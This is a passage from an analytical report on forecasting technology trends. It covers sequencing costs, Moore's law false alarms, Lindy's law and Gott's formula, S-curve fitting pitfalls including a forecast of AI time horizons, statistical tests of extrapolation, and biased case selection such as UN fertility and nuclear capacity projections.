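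Advertised prices also don't reliably indicate full costs. If the 2015 gap of 25–36% still applied, a $200 genome would cost a large centre about $250–270. But NHGRI's full cost of $525 in May 2022 was below the $600 that buyers were then said to pay, perhaps because large centres get discounts. A small laboratory that can't fill its machine will pay considerably more.

Some suppliers now compete on speed or read length. Biocompare's *Next Generation Sequencing Technology Update* explains that Roche, the Swiss healthcare company, converts DNA into a much larger synthetic molecule that is easier to read as it passes through a nanopore. According to Vilella, Roche and its partners have claimed a record of under four hours for a clinical genome. Oxford Nanopore, a British company, is aiming for about $345 per genome, more than Illumina charges, but its machines read much longer pieces of DNA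 and can detect changes that short reads miss. NHGRI's measure would not reflect gains in speed or read length.

On price alone, the decline has picked up again. The price fell from $600 in late 2022 to $200 in August 2025, or about 32% a year. If Element delivers a $100 genome by the end of 2026, the rate since 2022 will be about 35%, the same as in the Sanger years. These rates overstate the trend because they start just before a large price cut. From Illumina's $1,000 in January 2014 to its $200 in 2025, the advertised price fell by only 13% a year. The steep phase ended in 2011, and the decline then slowed, with at least one flat stretch of several years. Suppliers have announced nothing that would bring back a fall of 82% a year, which would take the price from $200 to $1 in about three years.

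## Which warning signs came before the ends, and how often were they false alarms?

Public warning signs appeared before the end of each trend that stopped, but most of them also appeared in trends that continued. The most useful sign was a drawback that grew faster than the benefit, such as the heat from faster processors or the fuel burned by faster airliners. Several years ahead, it indicated why the trend would end, but not when.

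### The signals in each case

The table counts the years between an early public sign and the end of the trend. It dates the end to 2026 for solar additions, 2004 for clock speed, 1970 for airliner speed and 2011 for the steep fall in sequencing cost. Shale output is still near its record, so any sign in its column has been a false alarm so far.

| Signal | Solar additions | Clock speed | Airliner speed | Sequencing cost | Shale output |
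|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculable physical limit | None nearby | Yes, 5–6 years | Yes, about 10 years | None nearby | None agreed |
| Side cost rising faster than the benefit | Yes, 7 years (midday power worth less) | Yes, 5 years (heat) | Yes, about 10 years (fuel and noise) | Only outside the measured cost, 2 years (data analysis) | Yes, in one field (crowded wells) |
| Users no longer gaining from more | Partly, 2 years (negative prices) | Partly, 8 years in the data (slow memory) | Yes, 5 years | Partly, 2 years (too few samples) | No |
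| Dependence on one policy or supplier | Yes, 7 years (China) | No | Yes, 8 years (state funding) | Clear only afterwards (Illumina) | No, but output follows the oil price |
| Visible bend in the data | Yes, 1 year | Under 2 years | Yes, during the 1960s | Yes, about 1 year | Yes, in 2015 and 2020 |
| Warnings from insiders | Yes, under 1 year | Yes, 3–6 years | Yes, 4 years | No clear one | Yes, mostly from outside critics |

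The warning signs look more useful in this report than they were at the time, because anyone who knows how a trend ended can find a warning that fits. Goodmanson and Romberg at Boeing knew the drawbacks of supersonic flight and still forecast a large fleet. Borkar foresaw the heat problem but not the end of rising clock speeds.

Slowdowns in the data were either late warnings or false alarms. Clock speeds were growing faster than ever until 2002. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2006), a US defence research centre, noted in slides from September 2006 that processor speed had stalled for the first time in 35 years, but Intel had given up pursuing higher clock speeds two years earlier. Shale output turned downwards twice and recovered both times.

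Insiders also disagreed. In the late 1990s, AFCEA reported that designers at Intel and Lucent thought chips were far from their ultimate limits. Around the same time, three Intel engineers published a list of limits they expected the industry to reach in 2002.

The best clue in sequencing, the one-time switch to a new method, doesn't fit any row, and it gave no date either.

### Four false alarms about Moore's law

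Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors per chip, is a good test of these signals because experts have often predicted its end. In Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*, the chip analyst G. D. Hutcheson says his record against such predictions is 38–0. He doesn't list the 38, and the score depends on what counts as Moore's law. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore complained in 1995 that people used the term for almost anything in the industry that made a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

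The four predictions below are easier to check because each named a specific limit. A micron is a thousandth of a millimetre, or 1,000 nanometres (nm).

| Made | Limit | Expected | How engineers passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Transistor channels of about 0.15–0.24 microns | Within a decade | Thinner insulators, shallower parts and uneven doping |
| 1977–80 | Printing with light down to about 1.4 microns | By the end of the 1980s | Larger lenses, better light-sensitive coatings and tighter process control |
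| 1995 | Printing with conventional optics down to 0.18 microns | About 2001 | Shorter wavelengths, computer-adjusted masks and repeated exposures |
| 1998 | Silicon dioxide insulators about 1.6 nm thick | 2002 | More leakage at first, then new insulators and transistor shapes |

The 1972 estimate came from Hoeneisen and Mead's *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*. Current in a transistor flows through a channel between two regions called the source and the drain. A zone without free charge surrounds each region, and if the channel is so short that the zones meet, the transistor can't switch off. Designers can make the zones thinner by adding more of the impurities that control how silicon conducts (doping). But heavier doping requires a stronger electric field across the transistor's insulating layer, and too strong a field destroys the layer. Hoeneisen and Mead calculated a minimum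 channel length of about 0.24 microns at 2 volts, and 0.15 microns in the extreme case. With channels that short, chips could hold about a thousand times as many transistors as they did in 1972. The number was doubling every year, which multiplies it by 1,024 in ten years, so the industry would reach this limit within a decade.

Hoeneisen and Mead said the limit applied only to transistors as people then knew them. They also allowed a field only half as strong as the one that would damage the insulator. By 1998, Intel was testing transistors with 0.12-micron channels. Its engineers had made the source and drain shallower near the channel and put extra doping only where it was needed.

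The next alarm concerned lithography, the process of printing circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced the error to the assumptions that experts put into a standard formula:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures the size of the lens, and k depends mainly on the lens design and the light-sensitive coating. Experts thought the shortest usable wavelength was 0.24 microns, k was 1, and NA could not exceed 0.167. These values give 0.24 / 0.167, or 1.44 microns.

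The lens limit came partly from what chip makers wanted. A lens with a larger numerical aperture (NA) prints finer lines but keeps them in focus over a shorter distance, 0.5 × wavelength / NA². Dividing this distance by the smallest feature, k × wavelength / NA, gives 0.5 / (k × NA). Chip makers wanted a focus range three times the size of the smallest feature, which limited NA to 0.167 with k at 1. When they learned to work with a ratio of one, NA could rise to 0.5 and the smallest feature shrank to 0.48 microns. Nikon and Canon learned to make the larger lenses, and better coatings and process control reduced k to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. The experts had treated their customers' habits and the equipment of the day as physical limits.

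By 1994, according to Henderson, experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected optical lithography to lose its lead within three or four years. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) wrote that he saw no way for conventional optics to go below 0.18 microns. He recalled that he and others had once said the same about one micron, but thought the problem was more fundamental this time.

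Engineers passed that limit too. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, explains how computers distort the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image has the right shape. Using light with a wavelength of 193 nm, the industry reached the chip generation it calls 14 nm. A single exposure with the best lenses of 2008 still couldn't print features below about 37 nm, according to SPIE's *FAB Expectations*, so chip makers split the pattern between two or more masks to make smaller features.

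Moore worried even more about cost. A typical machine for making chips had cost about $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. Hutcheson replies that factories now cost about ten times as much as in the mid-1990s without creating an economic barrier. The industry could afford such a steep increase because, by Moore's own figures, the cost of a transistor had fallen about ten-million-fold since 1960, far more than the cost of the machines had risen.

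### One list, two outcomes

The 1998 alarm is the most instructive of the four because part of it was right. *MOS Scaling*, by Thompson, Packan and Bohr, listed six limits that Intel's transistors were approaching. One was the thickness of the silicon dioxide that insulates the transistor's gate. Below about 1.6 nm, too many electrons would pass straight through it. The Register's *Intel admits founder's Law on its last legs* (1999) reported another warning from Packan but added that earlier claims of a standstill had proved false.

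The three engineers also suggested a possible solution, using other materials that could be thicker and still control the channel just as well. Chip makers kept shrinking transistors and put up with more leakage until around 2007, about five years after the predicted crisis, when they switched to an insulator containing hafnium. Transistors continued to shrink after that, and chip makers later adopted a design with the channel in a raised fin, which gives the gate better control and reduces leakage.

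The engineers also listed a limit on threshold voltage, which they thought could not go below about 0.25 volts without unacceptable leakage. This problem kept supply voltages high and ended the rapid growth of clock speeds. So the same experts, using the same kind of calculation, gave a false alarm about transistor density and a correct warning about clock speed. Replacing the insulator solved the density problem because that limit was specific to one material, but leakage near the threshold comes from the heat energy of electrons, so it affects every conventional transistor.

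Moore's law has also slowed before. In 1975 Moore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to two, because designers had used up the wasted space on the chip. He expected the slowdown around 1980 rather than immediately, because he knew that Intel was about to release a new type of memory chip that was much denser. Those chips proved too sensitive to stray radiation and never went on sale, so growth slowed immediately. Moore was right about the cause, but his date was about five years too late and would have been closer without the inside information.

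Estimates of the final limit still vary widely. In 2008, SPIE expected chip features to reach atomic scale by the mid-2040s if they kept shrinking at the same rate. *Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law* (2015) puts the limits 30–40 years away, between 2045 and 2055. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* gives no date, but predicts that Moore's law will eventually break down because it is "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature".

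### Will a new method always take over?

Moore's law survived because engineers kept finding new methods as old ones reached their limits. For lithography, ASML's *The ongoing evolution of Moore's Law* lists shorter wavelengths, larger lenses, immersing the lens in liquid, multiple exposures and, most recently, extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). The succession argument applies the same pattern to other technologies. Each method follows an S-curve, but a new one may start to grow as the old one levels off, so the overall trend continues.

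The writer Lizka Vaintrob argues that sceptics can be right about the causes of a trend and wrong about its future. They correctly predict that whatever is driving the trend will run out, but then something that neither side expected replaces it. Vaintrob thinks this happens because the drivers people can name are only part of the cause, strong incentives push people to look for alternatives, and an obstacle is easier to see than a solution nobody has found yet. She therefore gives some weight to simple extrapolation, even when the people extrapolating have misunderstood the causes. She makes an exception for trends with an obvious ceiling, such as a baby's weight, and doesn't expect growth to be exactly exponential.

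The history of lithography supports her view that successors are hard to foresee. Experts expected light to reach its limits sooner than it did, and they expected X-rays or electron beams to replace it. IBM alone spent over $1 billion on X-ray lithography. According to SemiWiki, the X-ray effort rested mainly on the false assumption that light could not print features below 0.25 microns. Fabian Pease, a lithography researcher, notes that electron beams had produced lines finer than 100 nm by 1960, yet they never displaced light in chip factories.

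A critic of Vaintrob's argument replied that nothing ensures the next method will arrive when the current one levels off. The argument implies a series of S-curves, but not how long the flat stretches between them will last. Suppose each method doubles performance every two years for ten years. If the next method is ready when those ten years end, that pace continues. If it arrives five years later, performance doubles five times in fifteen years, or once every three years on average.

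Some gaps are much longer. US crude output peaked in 1970 and did not pass that level until 2018, after shale had become the main source. Airliners have gone more than fifty years without an affordable way to fly faster. Markov says people forecast 10 GHz processors because they assumed solutions long before anyone had developed them. He finds the same mistake in a 2004 roadmap for quantum computing.

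The argument is also hard to test, because Vaintrob cares about the underlying benefit, which may not be what people originally measured. Someone who chooses the measure afterwards will nearly always find one that continued. Computing power kept growing after 2004, so succession worked on that measure, but it failed for clock speed. Air travel also kept growing after planes stopped getting faster.

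If the measure is fixed in advance, the record is mixed. New methods kept transistor density growing and made sequencing costs fall much faster. The Permian Basin made up for weaker shale fields, and China and Japan made up for shrinking solar markets in Germany and Italy. But no new method kept clock speed or airliner speed rising, and no other country is large enough to make up for China's fall in solar additions in 2026. In most of the successful cases, the replacement was already working and affordable when the old source of growth faltered. Forecasters can check for such a replacement, although the new insulator of 2007 shows that progress sometimes continues without one.

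### Which signals gave a date?

A physical limit is weak evidence on its own that a trend will end. Physical limits came before the end of growth in clock speed and airliner speed, but they also appeared in all four false alarms about Moore's law. A limit is a stronger warning when engineers can't avoid it by changing a material, a tool or a customer's requirements.

Weighing a trend's drawbacks against its benefits separates the trends that stopped from those that continued better than looking at the drawbacks alone. Moore observed that shrinking transistors made them faster, cooler, cheaper and more reliable at the same time. Clock speeds could no longer rise without serious drawbacks once voltages stopped falling, and supersonic flight had such drawbacks from the start. But this warning sign can also appear much too early. After the IEA warned in 2019 about the falling value of midday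 solar power, annual solar additions grew about sixfold before they fell.

Dependence on a policy was the only warning sign that gave a usable date, which was the deadline in China's pricing reform. Yet earlier subsidy cuts had not stopped solar from growing worldwide. The difference in 2026 was China's size. It accounted for 57% of the world's solar installations in 2025, according to BloombergNEF.

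Five cases are too few to show how reliable any of these signals are. Even the side-cost test, the best of the six, missed the slowdown in measured sequencing costs and gave a false alarm in one shale field. A signal that matched all five outcomes would still be weak evidence. If each signal were a coin toss, a particular one would have a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five, and there would be about a 17% chance that at least one of the six did. The real chance of a lucky match is higher, because the signals are vague enough that someone who knows the outcome can often score them as right or wrong. Solar may resume its growth, which would turn one of the four ends into another false alarm.

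## How long should a trend last when its causes are poorly understood?

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander recommends Lindy's law as the default for trends that nobody can fully explain. Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it already has. It is a reasonable guess when the causes are completely unknown, but a poor substitute for knowing about a limit or a deadline, as clock speed and solar power both show. Statistical tests of past forecasts are a better guide than Lindy's law, though they mostly concern costs.

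### Where the 22% comes from

Suppose a trend will last T years in total, and someone looks at it at a random moment when it is t years old. The share of its life that has passed, t/T, is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least s more years if T is at least t + s, which means that t/T is at most t/(t + s). The probability of that is simply t/(t + s):

chance of lasting at least s more years = t / (t + s)

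Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so the trend was seven years old when he wrote. Its chance of lasting at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%, and its chance of lasting at least seven more is 7/14, or 50%.

He illustrates the idea with two geysers. According to their signs, the first last erupted 100,000 years ago and the second ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should expect only the second to erupt in the next hour. By the formula, the second has an 86% chance (60/70) of erupting in that time, and the first has about one chance in 900 million.

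Alexander says the trend should continue for seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The average is infinite under this formula, because a few trends would last extremely long. In a similar distribution with an average remaining life of seven years, the chance of survival is the square of t/(t + s), and the chance of an end within two years rises from 22% to 40%. Alexander admits that he doesn't know what his choice of distribution means in the case of AI.

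### Gott at the Berlin Wall

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993) published the formula in *Nature*. He had the idea in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the date of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. If his visit fell at the start of that middle half, the Wall would last another 24 years, three times its current age. If it fell at the end, the Wall would last another two years and eight months, a third of its current age. Gott told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of ending between those limits, and it came down 20 years later.

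With 95% confidence instead of 50%, the remaining life is between 1/39 of the current age and 39 times that age. Gott applied this to the human species, which is about 200,000 years old, and got a remaining life of between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years.

The Berlin Wall is weak evidence for the rule, because Gott wrote up his idea after the prediction had come true. He later tested the rule on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993. Gott reports that 94.55% of them left office within his 95% range, with one case still undecided. But the test was not demanding, because the range was so wide. For a leader who had served four years, it ran from about five more weeks to 156 more years.

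### Why a known age changes the answer

In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000), the physicist Carlton Caves argues that Gott's reasoning is valid only for something whose age the observer doesn't know, and he develops the argument in a sequel with the same title (Caves, 2008). If many things start at random times, then at any moment half of them are past the midpoint of their lives, whatever their lifespans are. But it doesn't follow that half of the eight-year-old ones will last another eight years.

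Suppose half of all technology trends last exactly 10 years and half last exactly 40. A nine-year-old trend then has a 50% chance of ending within a year, but Gott's formula gives 10%. A 12-year-old trend is certain to last another 28 years, but the formula gives only a 30% chance of that. The chance that a trend of known age will continue therefore depends on how long such trends usually last.

The formula is right at every age only if half the trends that reach any given age go on to reach twice that age. For example, of the trends that reach five years, half must reach 10, a quarter 20 and an eighth 40. Caves concludes that people should use Gott's rule only for things with no identifiable time scale. Technology trends may roughly fit this pattern, since some last a few years and others many decades, but Alexander gives no data on their lifespans.

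Even a little knowledge can improve on the rule. In 1996 Gott applied it to the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had last won the World Series in 1917. His formula gave them a 10% chance of winning again by 2005, which they did. As Caves points out, assuming only that each of 30 teams was equally likely to win each year gives a 26% chance. Gott's formula also gives a woman on her 50th birthday a one in three chance of living past 150.

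Alexander agrees that the best way to predict a trend is to understand what drives it, and recommends Lindy's law only for people who lack that understanding. He challenges anyone who expects AI progress to stop soon to either present a model of it or accept Lindy's law. But many people understand a trend only partly. Borkar couldn't predict when clock speeds would stop rising, but he knew that chips were heading for thousands of watts, which was a good reason to expect the trend to end sooner than Lindy's law implied.

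### Choosing a start date and a moment to ask

The formula's estimate depends heavily on when the trend began. If AI's rapid progress began in 2017, a date Alexander also mentions, the chance that it ends within two years falls from 22% to 18%. But he describes the rule as measuring the time since a trend last changed shape. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the "reasoning" models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. If progress changed pace then, the current trend was only 20 months old in May 2026, and the chance of another change within two years, either a speedup or a slowdown, was about 55%.

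People also tend to ask about a trend when it has become famous or seems to be in trouble, not at a random moment. The formula will overestimate how long the trend has left if they ask mostly because of signs of trouble, and may underestimate it if they ask because the trend has just started to attract attention. Correcting for this requires knowing why people are asking.

### Clock speed in 2003 and solar in 2025

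The table applies the formula at the end of 2003, just before clock speeds stopped rising quickly, and at the end of 2025, just before the expected fall in annual solar additions.

| Trend | Possible start | Age | Chance of ending within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 1971, first microprocessor | 32 | 3% |
| Clock speed | 1991, Intel reaches 100 MHz | 12 | 8% |
| Clock speed | 1997, growth speeds up | 6 | 14% |
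| Solar additions | 1958, first practical use, on a satellite | 67 | 1.5% |
| Solar additions | 1998, start of Creutzig's growth figures | 27 | 4% |
| Solar additions | 2018, last fall by GlobalData's count | 7 | 12.5% |

Two unlikely events don't prove a rule wrong, especially when they were chosen because the trends ended. But better estimates than the formula's were available both times. By the end of 2025, BloombergNEF's forecast implied that a fall in solar additions was slightly more likely than not. The firm knew about China's pricing reform, which the formula ignores. For clock speed, the formula counts 32 years of growth as evidence that growth will last, but each of those years also brought chips closer to the temperature at which growth would have to stop.

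The formula would have been more useful earlier in solar's growth. Applied in 2010 to the trend since 1998, it gives an 8% chance of the trend ending within a year and a 44% chance of it lasting at least another 15 years. Although the formula uses only the trend's age, it would have been a better guide to the next few years than the IEA's flat projections.

### Two ceilings for the same data

Early data are a poor guide to where a trend will level off, which limits the natural alternative of fitting an S-curve. The table gives an invented example in which two S-curves pass very close to all six yearly measurements, though one levels off at 1,000 and the other at 100,000.

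| Year | Measured | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 15 | 15.0 | 14.9 |
| 2 | 22 | 22.4 | 22.3 |
| 3 | 33 | 33.4 | 33.2 |
| 4 | 50 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| 5 | 73 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| 10 | – | 379 | 543 |
| 15 | – | 826 | 3,878 |
| 20 | – | 973 | 22,966 |

The curves differ by at most 1.5% over the first five years, but by year 20 one is more than 23 times as high as the other. They match closely at first because the lower curve's slightly higher initial growth rate (r is 0.41 instead of 0.40) offsets its earlier slowdown. Anyone fitting a curve can offset a lower ceiling with a higher growth rate in the same way.

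The lower curve fits these measurements better by the usual test, the sum of squared errors. If the last measurement were 74 instead of 73, the higher one would fit better. An error of about 1% in one data point can therefore change the preferred ceiling by a factor of 100. The ceiling becomes clear only once growth has slowed by more than the errors in the data, and by then a good part of the technology's possible growth has happened.

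### The Wharton forecast

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate, here 50%. METR had found that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data for the 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, was 6 June 2025.

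An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at that point, so their curve allowed time horizons to at most double from the June 2025 level.

Later models quickly passed that limit. In early 2026 the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, at at least 16 hours, about the most METR's tasks can reliably measure. Time horizons had more than tripled from a level that was already above June's. METR's original trend was also too low, though by less. At that trend's rate, five hours in November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, would have grown to only about seven and a half by March. Alexander ranks the Wharton forecast first in his list of trends that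 people wrongly expected to level off.

Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve by minimising the squared error in the time horizon itself. Missing a 100-minute horizon by 10% adds 100 to the total, while missing a four-minute horizon by 100% adds only 16. The early models had almost no influence as a result, and the latest few largely determined the ceiling. METR had fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because the two methods had different aims.

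They also offered a second model, in which a system's ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. The first curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its own in June 2026. The model predicts that progress will level off unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so by March it was too low as well. But the idea behind it is reasonable, and much the same as the succession argument.

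Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They have a good case that such forecasts are fragile. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four kinds of curve to an updated version of METR's data and found that they matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimates for recent models, which matter most for detecting a slowdown, by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. A later version of the Wharton paper, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, still puts the inflection point in the past but adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

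### How well has extrapolation worked?

The best evidence on extrapolation comes from checking forecasts made from past dates against what happened later, as Lafond and colleagues did. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting formulas this way on the costs of 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. The experience curve gave the best forecasts, and assuming a constant percentage fall each year was nearly as accurate.

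More flexible formulas tended to forecast worse. One that combined the effects of time and cumulative production fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Another with an extra parameter did poorly over long periods, probably also because of its flexibility. An S-curve has one more parameter than an exponential too, so a closer fit to past data is a poor reason to trust its forecast.

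In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. Each forecast used only the previous five yearly changes in cost. Up to 11 years ahead, they found no significant tendency for the forecasts to be too high or too low. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast. Using more years of past data improved the forecasts, up to 16 years, the most they could test properly.

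These results probably make extrapolation look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period. A forecaster at the start would not have known which ones to leave out. Most of the remaining 53 were chemicals, and much of the chemical data ended in the early 1970s.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, found errors in the other direction. For six energy technologies, they checked experts' estimates and model-based extrapolations from various earlier years against actual costs in 2019. The extrapolations were closer, and their ranges were more likely to include the actual cost, but both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology. The experts' ranges for 2030 were also generally narrower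 than the models', which suggests that experts were too confident as well as too pessimistic.

Meng and colleagues think the likely reason was that widespread policies, along with social and market forces, had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the forecast errors for the six technologies partly have a common cause, much like the errors in the EIA's gas projections before the shale boom. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, one of the researchers similarly warns that the study covers one period and a group of related technologies. Farmer and Lafond also found slightly slower progress than forecast over long periods, so there is no general rule that extrapolations are too cautious.

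### How the range widens

Forecast errors grow with time as yearly shocks accumulate. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks also tend to persist, so a bad year is often followed by another. Accounting for this persistence roughly doubled the expected squared error.

They applied their method to solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, reaching $0.82 per watt in 2013. The table uses their estimates to calculate later prices in 2013 dollars. The actual price should fall within the range about two-thirds of the time.

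| Year | Central forecast | Range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.64–0.86 | 1.4 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.31–0.80 | 2.6 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.15–0.62 | 4.3 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.05–0.42 | 7.9 |

Even with 33 years of data, the top of the forecast range for solar panel prices in 2030 is almost eight times the bottom. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%. The direction of the trend was therefore much easier to forecast than the price. Nagy and colleagues got a similar result for the cost of electricity from home solar systems, using data up to 2009. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

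Fast-improving technologies are harder to forecast. Farmer and Lafond found that the typical yearly shock was almost proportional to a technology's rate of improvement. The cost of genome sequencing varied so much around its trend that a one-year forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of more than two.

Ranges like these also depend on the forecaster having chosen the right kind of formula. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, found that equally defensible versions of the experience curve gave materially different costs even with the same learning rate. Agreement between two formulas offers little reassurance, because Lafond and colleagues found that when an extrapolation over time was too high or too low, the experience curve usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

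All these tests concern a technology's cost, which may be easier to forecast than how much of it people build. Farmer and Lafond's early work on production suggested that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. One example is their own extrapolation, which had solar supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027.

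## Are the famous cases a fair sample of technology trends?

The famous cases are not a fair sample. People mostly hear about a forecast when its error was large, when somebody drew a striking chart of it, or when it suits a writer's conclusion. All three are true of the IEA's solar projections. Hardly anyone writes about a trend that levelled off about when forecasters expected, because none of these reasons applies.

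Bentham's Bulldog's *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* uses the famous cases in a typical way. It argues that people underrate exponential growth, citing solar power and the early spread of COVID-19. It accepts that AI progress might plateau but gives no example of an exponential trend that stopped, although COVID-19 could be one, since epidemics follow S-curves.

### Alexander's list

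In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander ranks three cases in which forecasters saw an S-curve too early: the Wharton forecast of AI time horizons first, solar power second and UN projections of birth rates third. A trend qualifies for the list only if somebody declared it over too soon. The list shows that such mistakes happen, which is all Alexander's argument needs, but it can't show how often trends continue. Alexander also mentions two trends that may have ended, the airspeed record and South Korea's falling birth rate, but neither counts against the forecasters in his ranking.

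The three entries are also unequal as evidence. The UN and the IEA erred over many editions, while the Wharton entry is one forecast that failed within months. Ge and colleagues had also written that continued exponential improvement was plausible. The solar entry was already out of date when Alexander wrote in May 2026 that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year. Growth in annual additions had been slowing since 2023, and BloombergNEF expected a slight fall.

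### The UN's record on births and population

In Do the Math's *Whiff After Whiff* (2024), the physicist Tom Murphy selected the countries where the fertility rate, the average number of children per woman, fell by the largest percentage from 2010 to 2019. He compared those falls with five editions of the UN's projections. Finland's rate fell from 1.86 to 1.36 and South Korea's from 1.22 to 0.91, while the UN kept projecting that both would recover.

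Murphy called his test unbiased, but he had chosen these countries by their outcomes. Even if the UN's projections were too high as often as too low, the countries with the steepest falls would mostly be ones where they were too high. He also checked the three most populous countries, which is a fairer test because he chose them by size. Fertility fell from 2.60 to 2.11 in India, from 1.69 to 1.50 in China and from 1.93 to 1.69 in the United States. The UN's projections were too high for all three, so the bias was real in some important countries.

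The UN's forecasts may err in the other direction where fertility is high. A reader who had published a paper on the question replied to Murphy that fertility had fallen less than the UN expected in most of the countries where the most future births are expected. The Overpopulation Project's *The imminence (or otherwise) of depopulation* accepts Murphy's view for low-fertility regions but warns that the UN's world projection could still prove too low. The group campaigns on overpopulation, so it has a reason to stress that risk.

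Until the late 1990s, according to the Population Reference Bureau, the UN assumed that fertility in most countries would rise or fall to about 2.1 children per woman, the level that keeps a population constant. This assumption makes projections too high for countries that stay below 2.1, and too low for countries that approach it from above more slowly than expected. Alexander's chart shows only countries with falling birth rates.

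The same UN projections look excellent for world population. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) found that most differed from the latest estimates by 1–2%, and none since 1968 by more than 5%. The 1968 edition projected 4.46 billion people for 1980, when there were 4.44 billion. Regional errors partly cancelled out, and population responds slowly to changes in fertility. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) also found small errors for the world and larger ones for individual countries and for the very young and very old.

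Forecasters who react to a run of misses can drop a forecast that was nearly right about when a trend would turn, as South Korea's statistical office did with fertility. In 2021 it expected fertility to bottom out at 0.70 in 2024 and then rise. Two years later it expected the fall to continue to 0.65 in 2025, The Japan Times (2023) reported. Fertility instead rose from 0.72 in 2023 to about 0.75 in 2024, so the 2021 forecast had missed the turning point by about a year.

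### Forecasts that were repeatedly too high

Nuclear power is the most important missing case. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body, forecast 4,450 GW of nuclear capacity worldwide by 2000. The world had about 350 GW in 2000, so the forecast was almost 13 times too high. The International Energy Agency's 2010 projection of solar capacity in 2024 was too low by about the same factor, though it looked 14 years ahead instead of 26.

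The table shows forecasts of US nuclear capacity in 1980, as collected by the IAEA. The country actually had about 52 GW that year.

| Forecast made | Capacity expected in 1980 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 GW | 23% too low |
| 1964 | 75 GW | 44% too high |
| 1966 | 95 GW | 83% too high |
| 1967 | 145 GW | 179% too high |
| 1971 | 151 GW | 190% too high |
| 1972 | 132 GW | 154% too high |
| 1974 | 102 GW | 96% too high |

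Upward revisions are weak evidence that a forecast was too low until someone has built the capacity. Between 1962 and 1971, forecasters raised their figure for nuclear power almost fourfold, mostly in response to orders and plans. At the time, nuclear power would have looked like a technology that kept outrunning its forecasts, but utilities later cancelled many of the reactors. By contrast, the IEA raised its solar figures in response to panels that had already been installed.

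The cuts to nuclear forecasts after 1971 were also too small. The IAEA Bulletin (1989) plots the agency's low estimates of world nuclear capacity from five editions between 1980 and 1987, and the later estimates are lower. Hoekstra's solar chart shows the opposite pattern, with later forecasts higher. The Bulletin attributes many of the reactor cancellations and delays to slower growth in electricity use.

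Forecasters had overestimated that growth too, by extrapolating an exponential trend. French electricity use roughly doubled in the 1960s, from 72 terawatt-hours (TWh) to 140. If it had kept doubling every decade, it would have reached 396 TWh in 1985. Official reports from 1968, 1970 and 1973 all forecast 400 TWh for that year, according to figures reproduced by Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power. Actual use was 303 TWh. The 1973 report also forecast 750 TWh for 2000, which was 74% too high.

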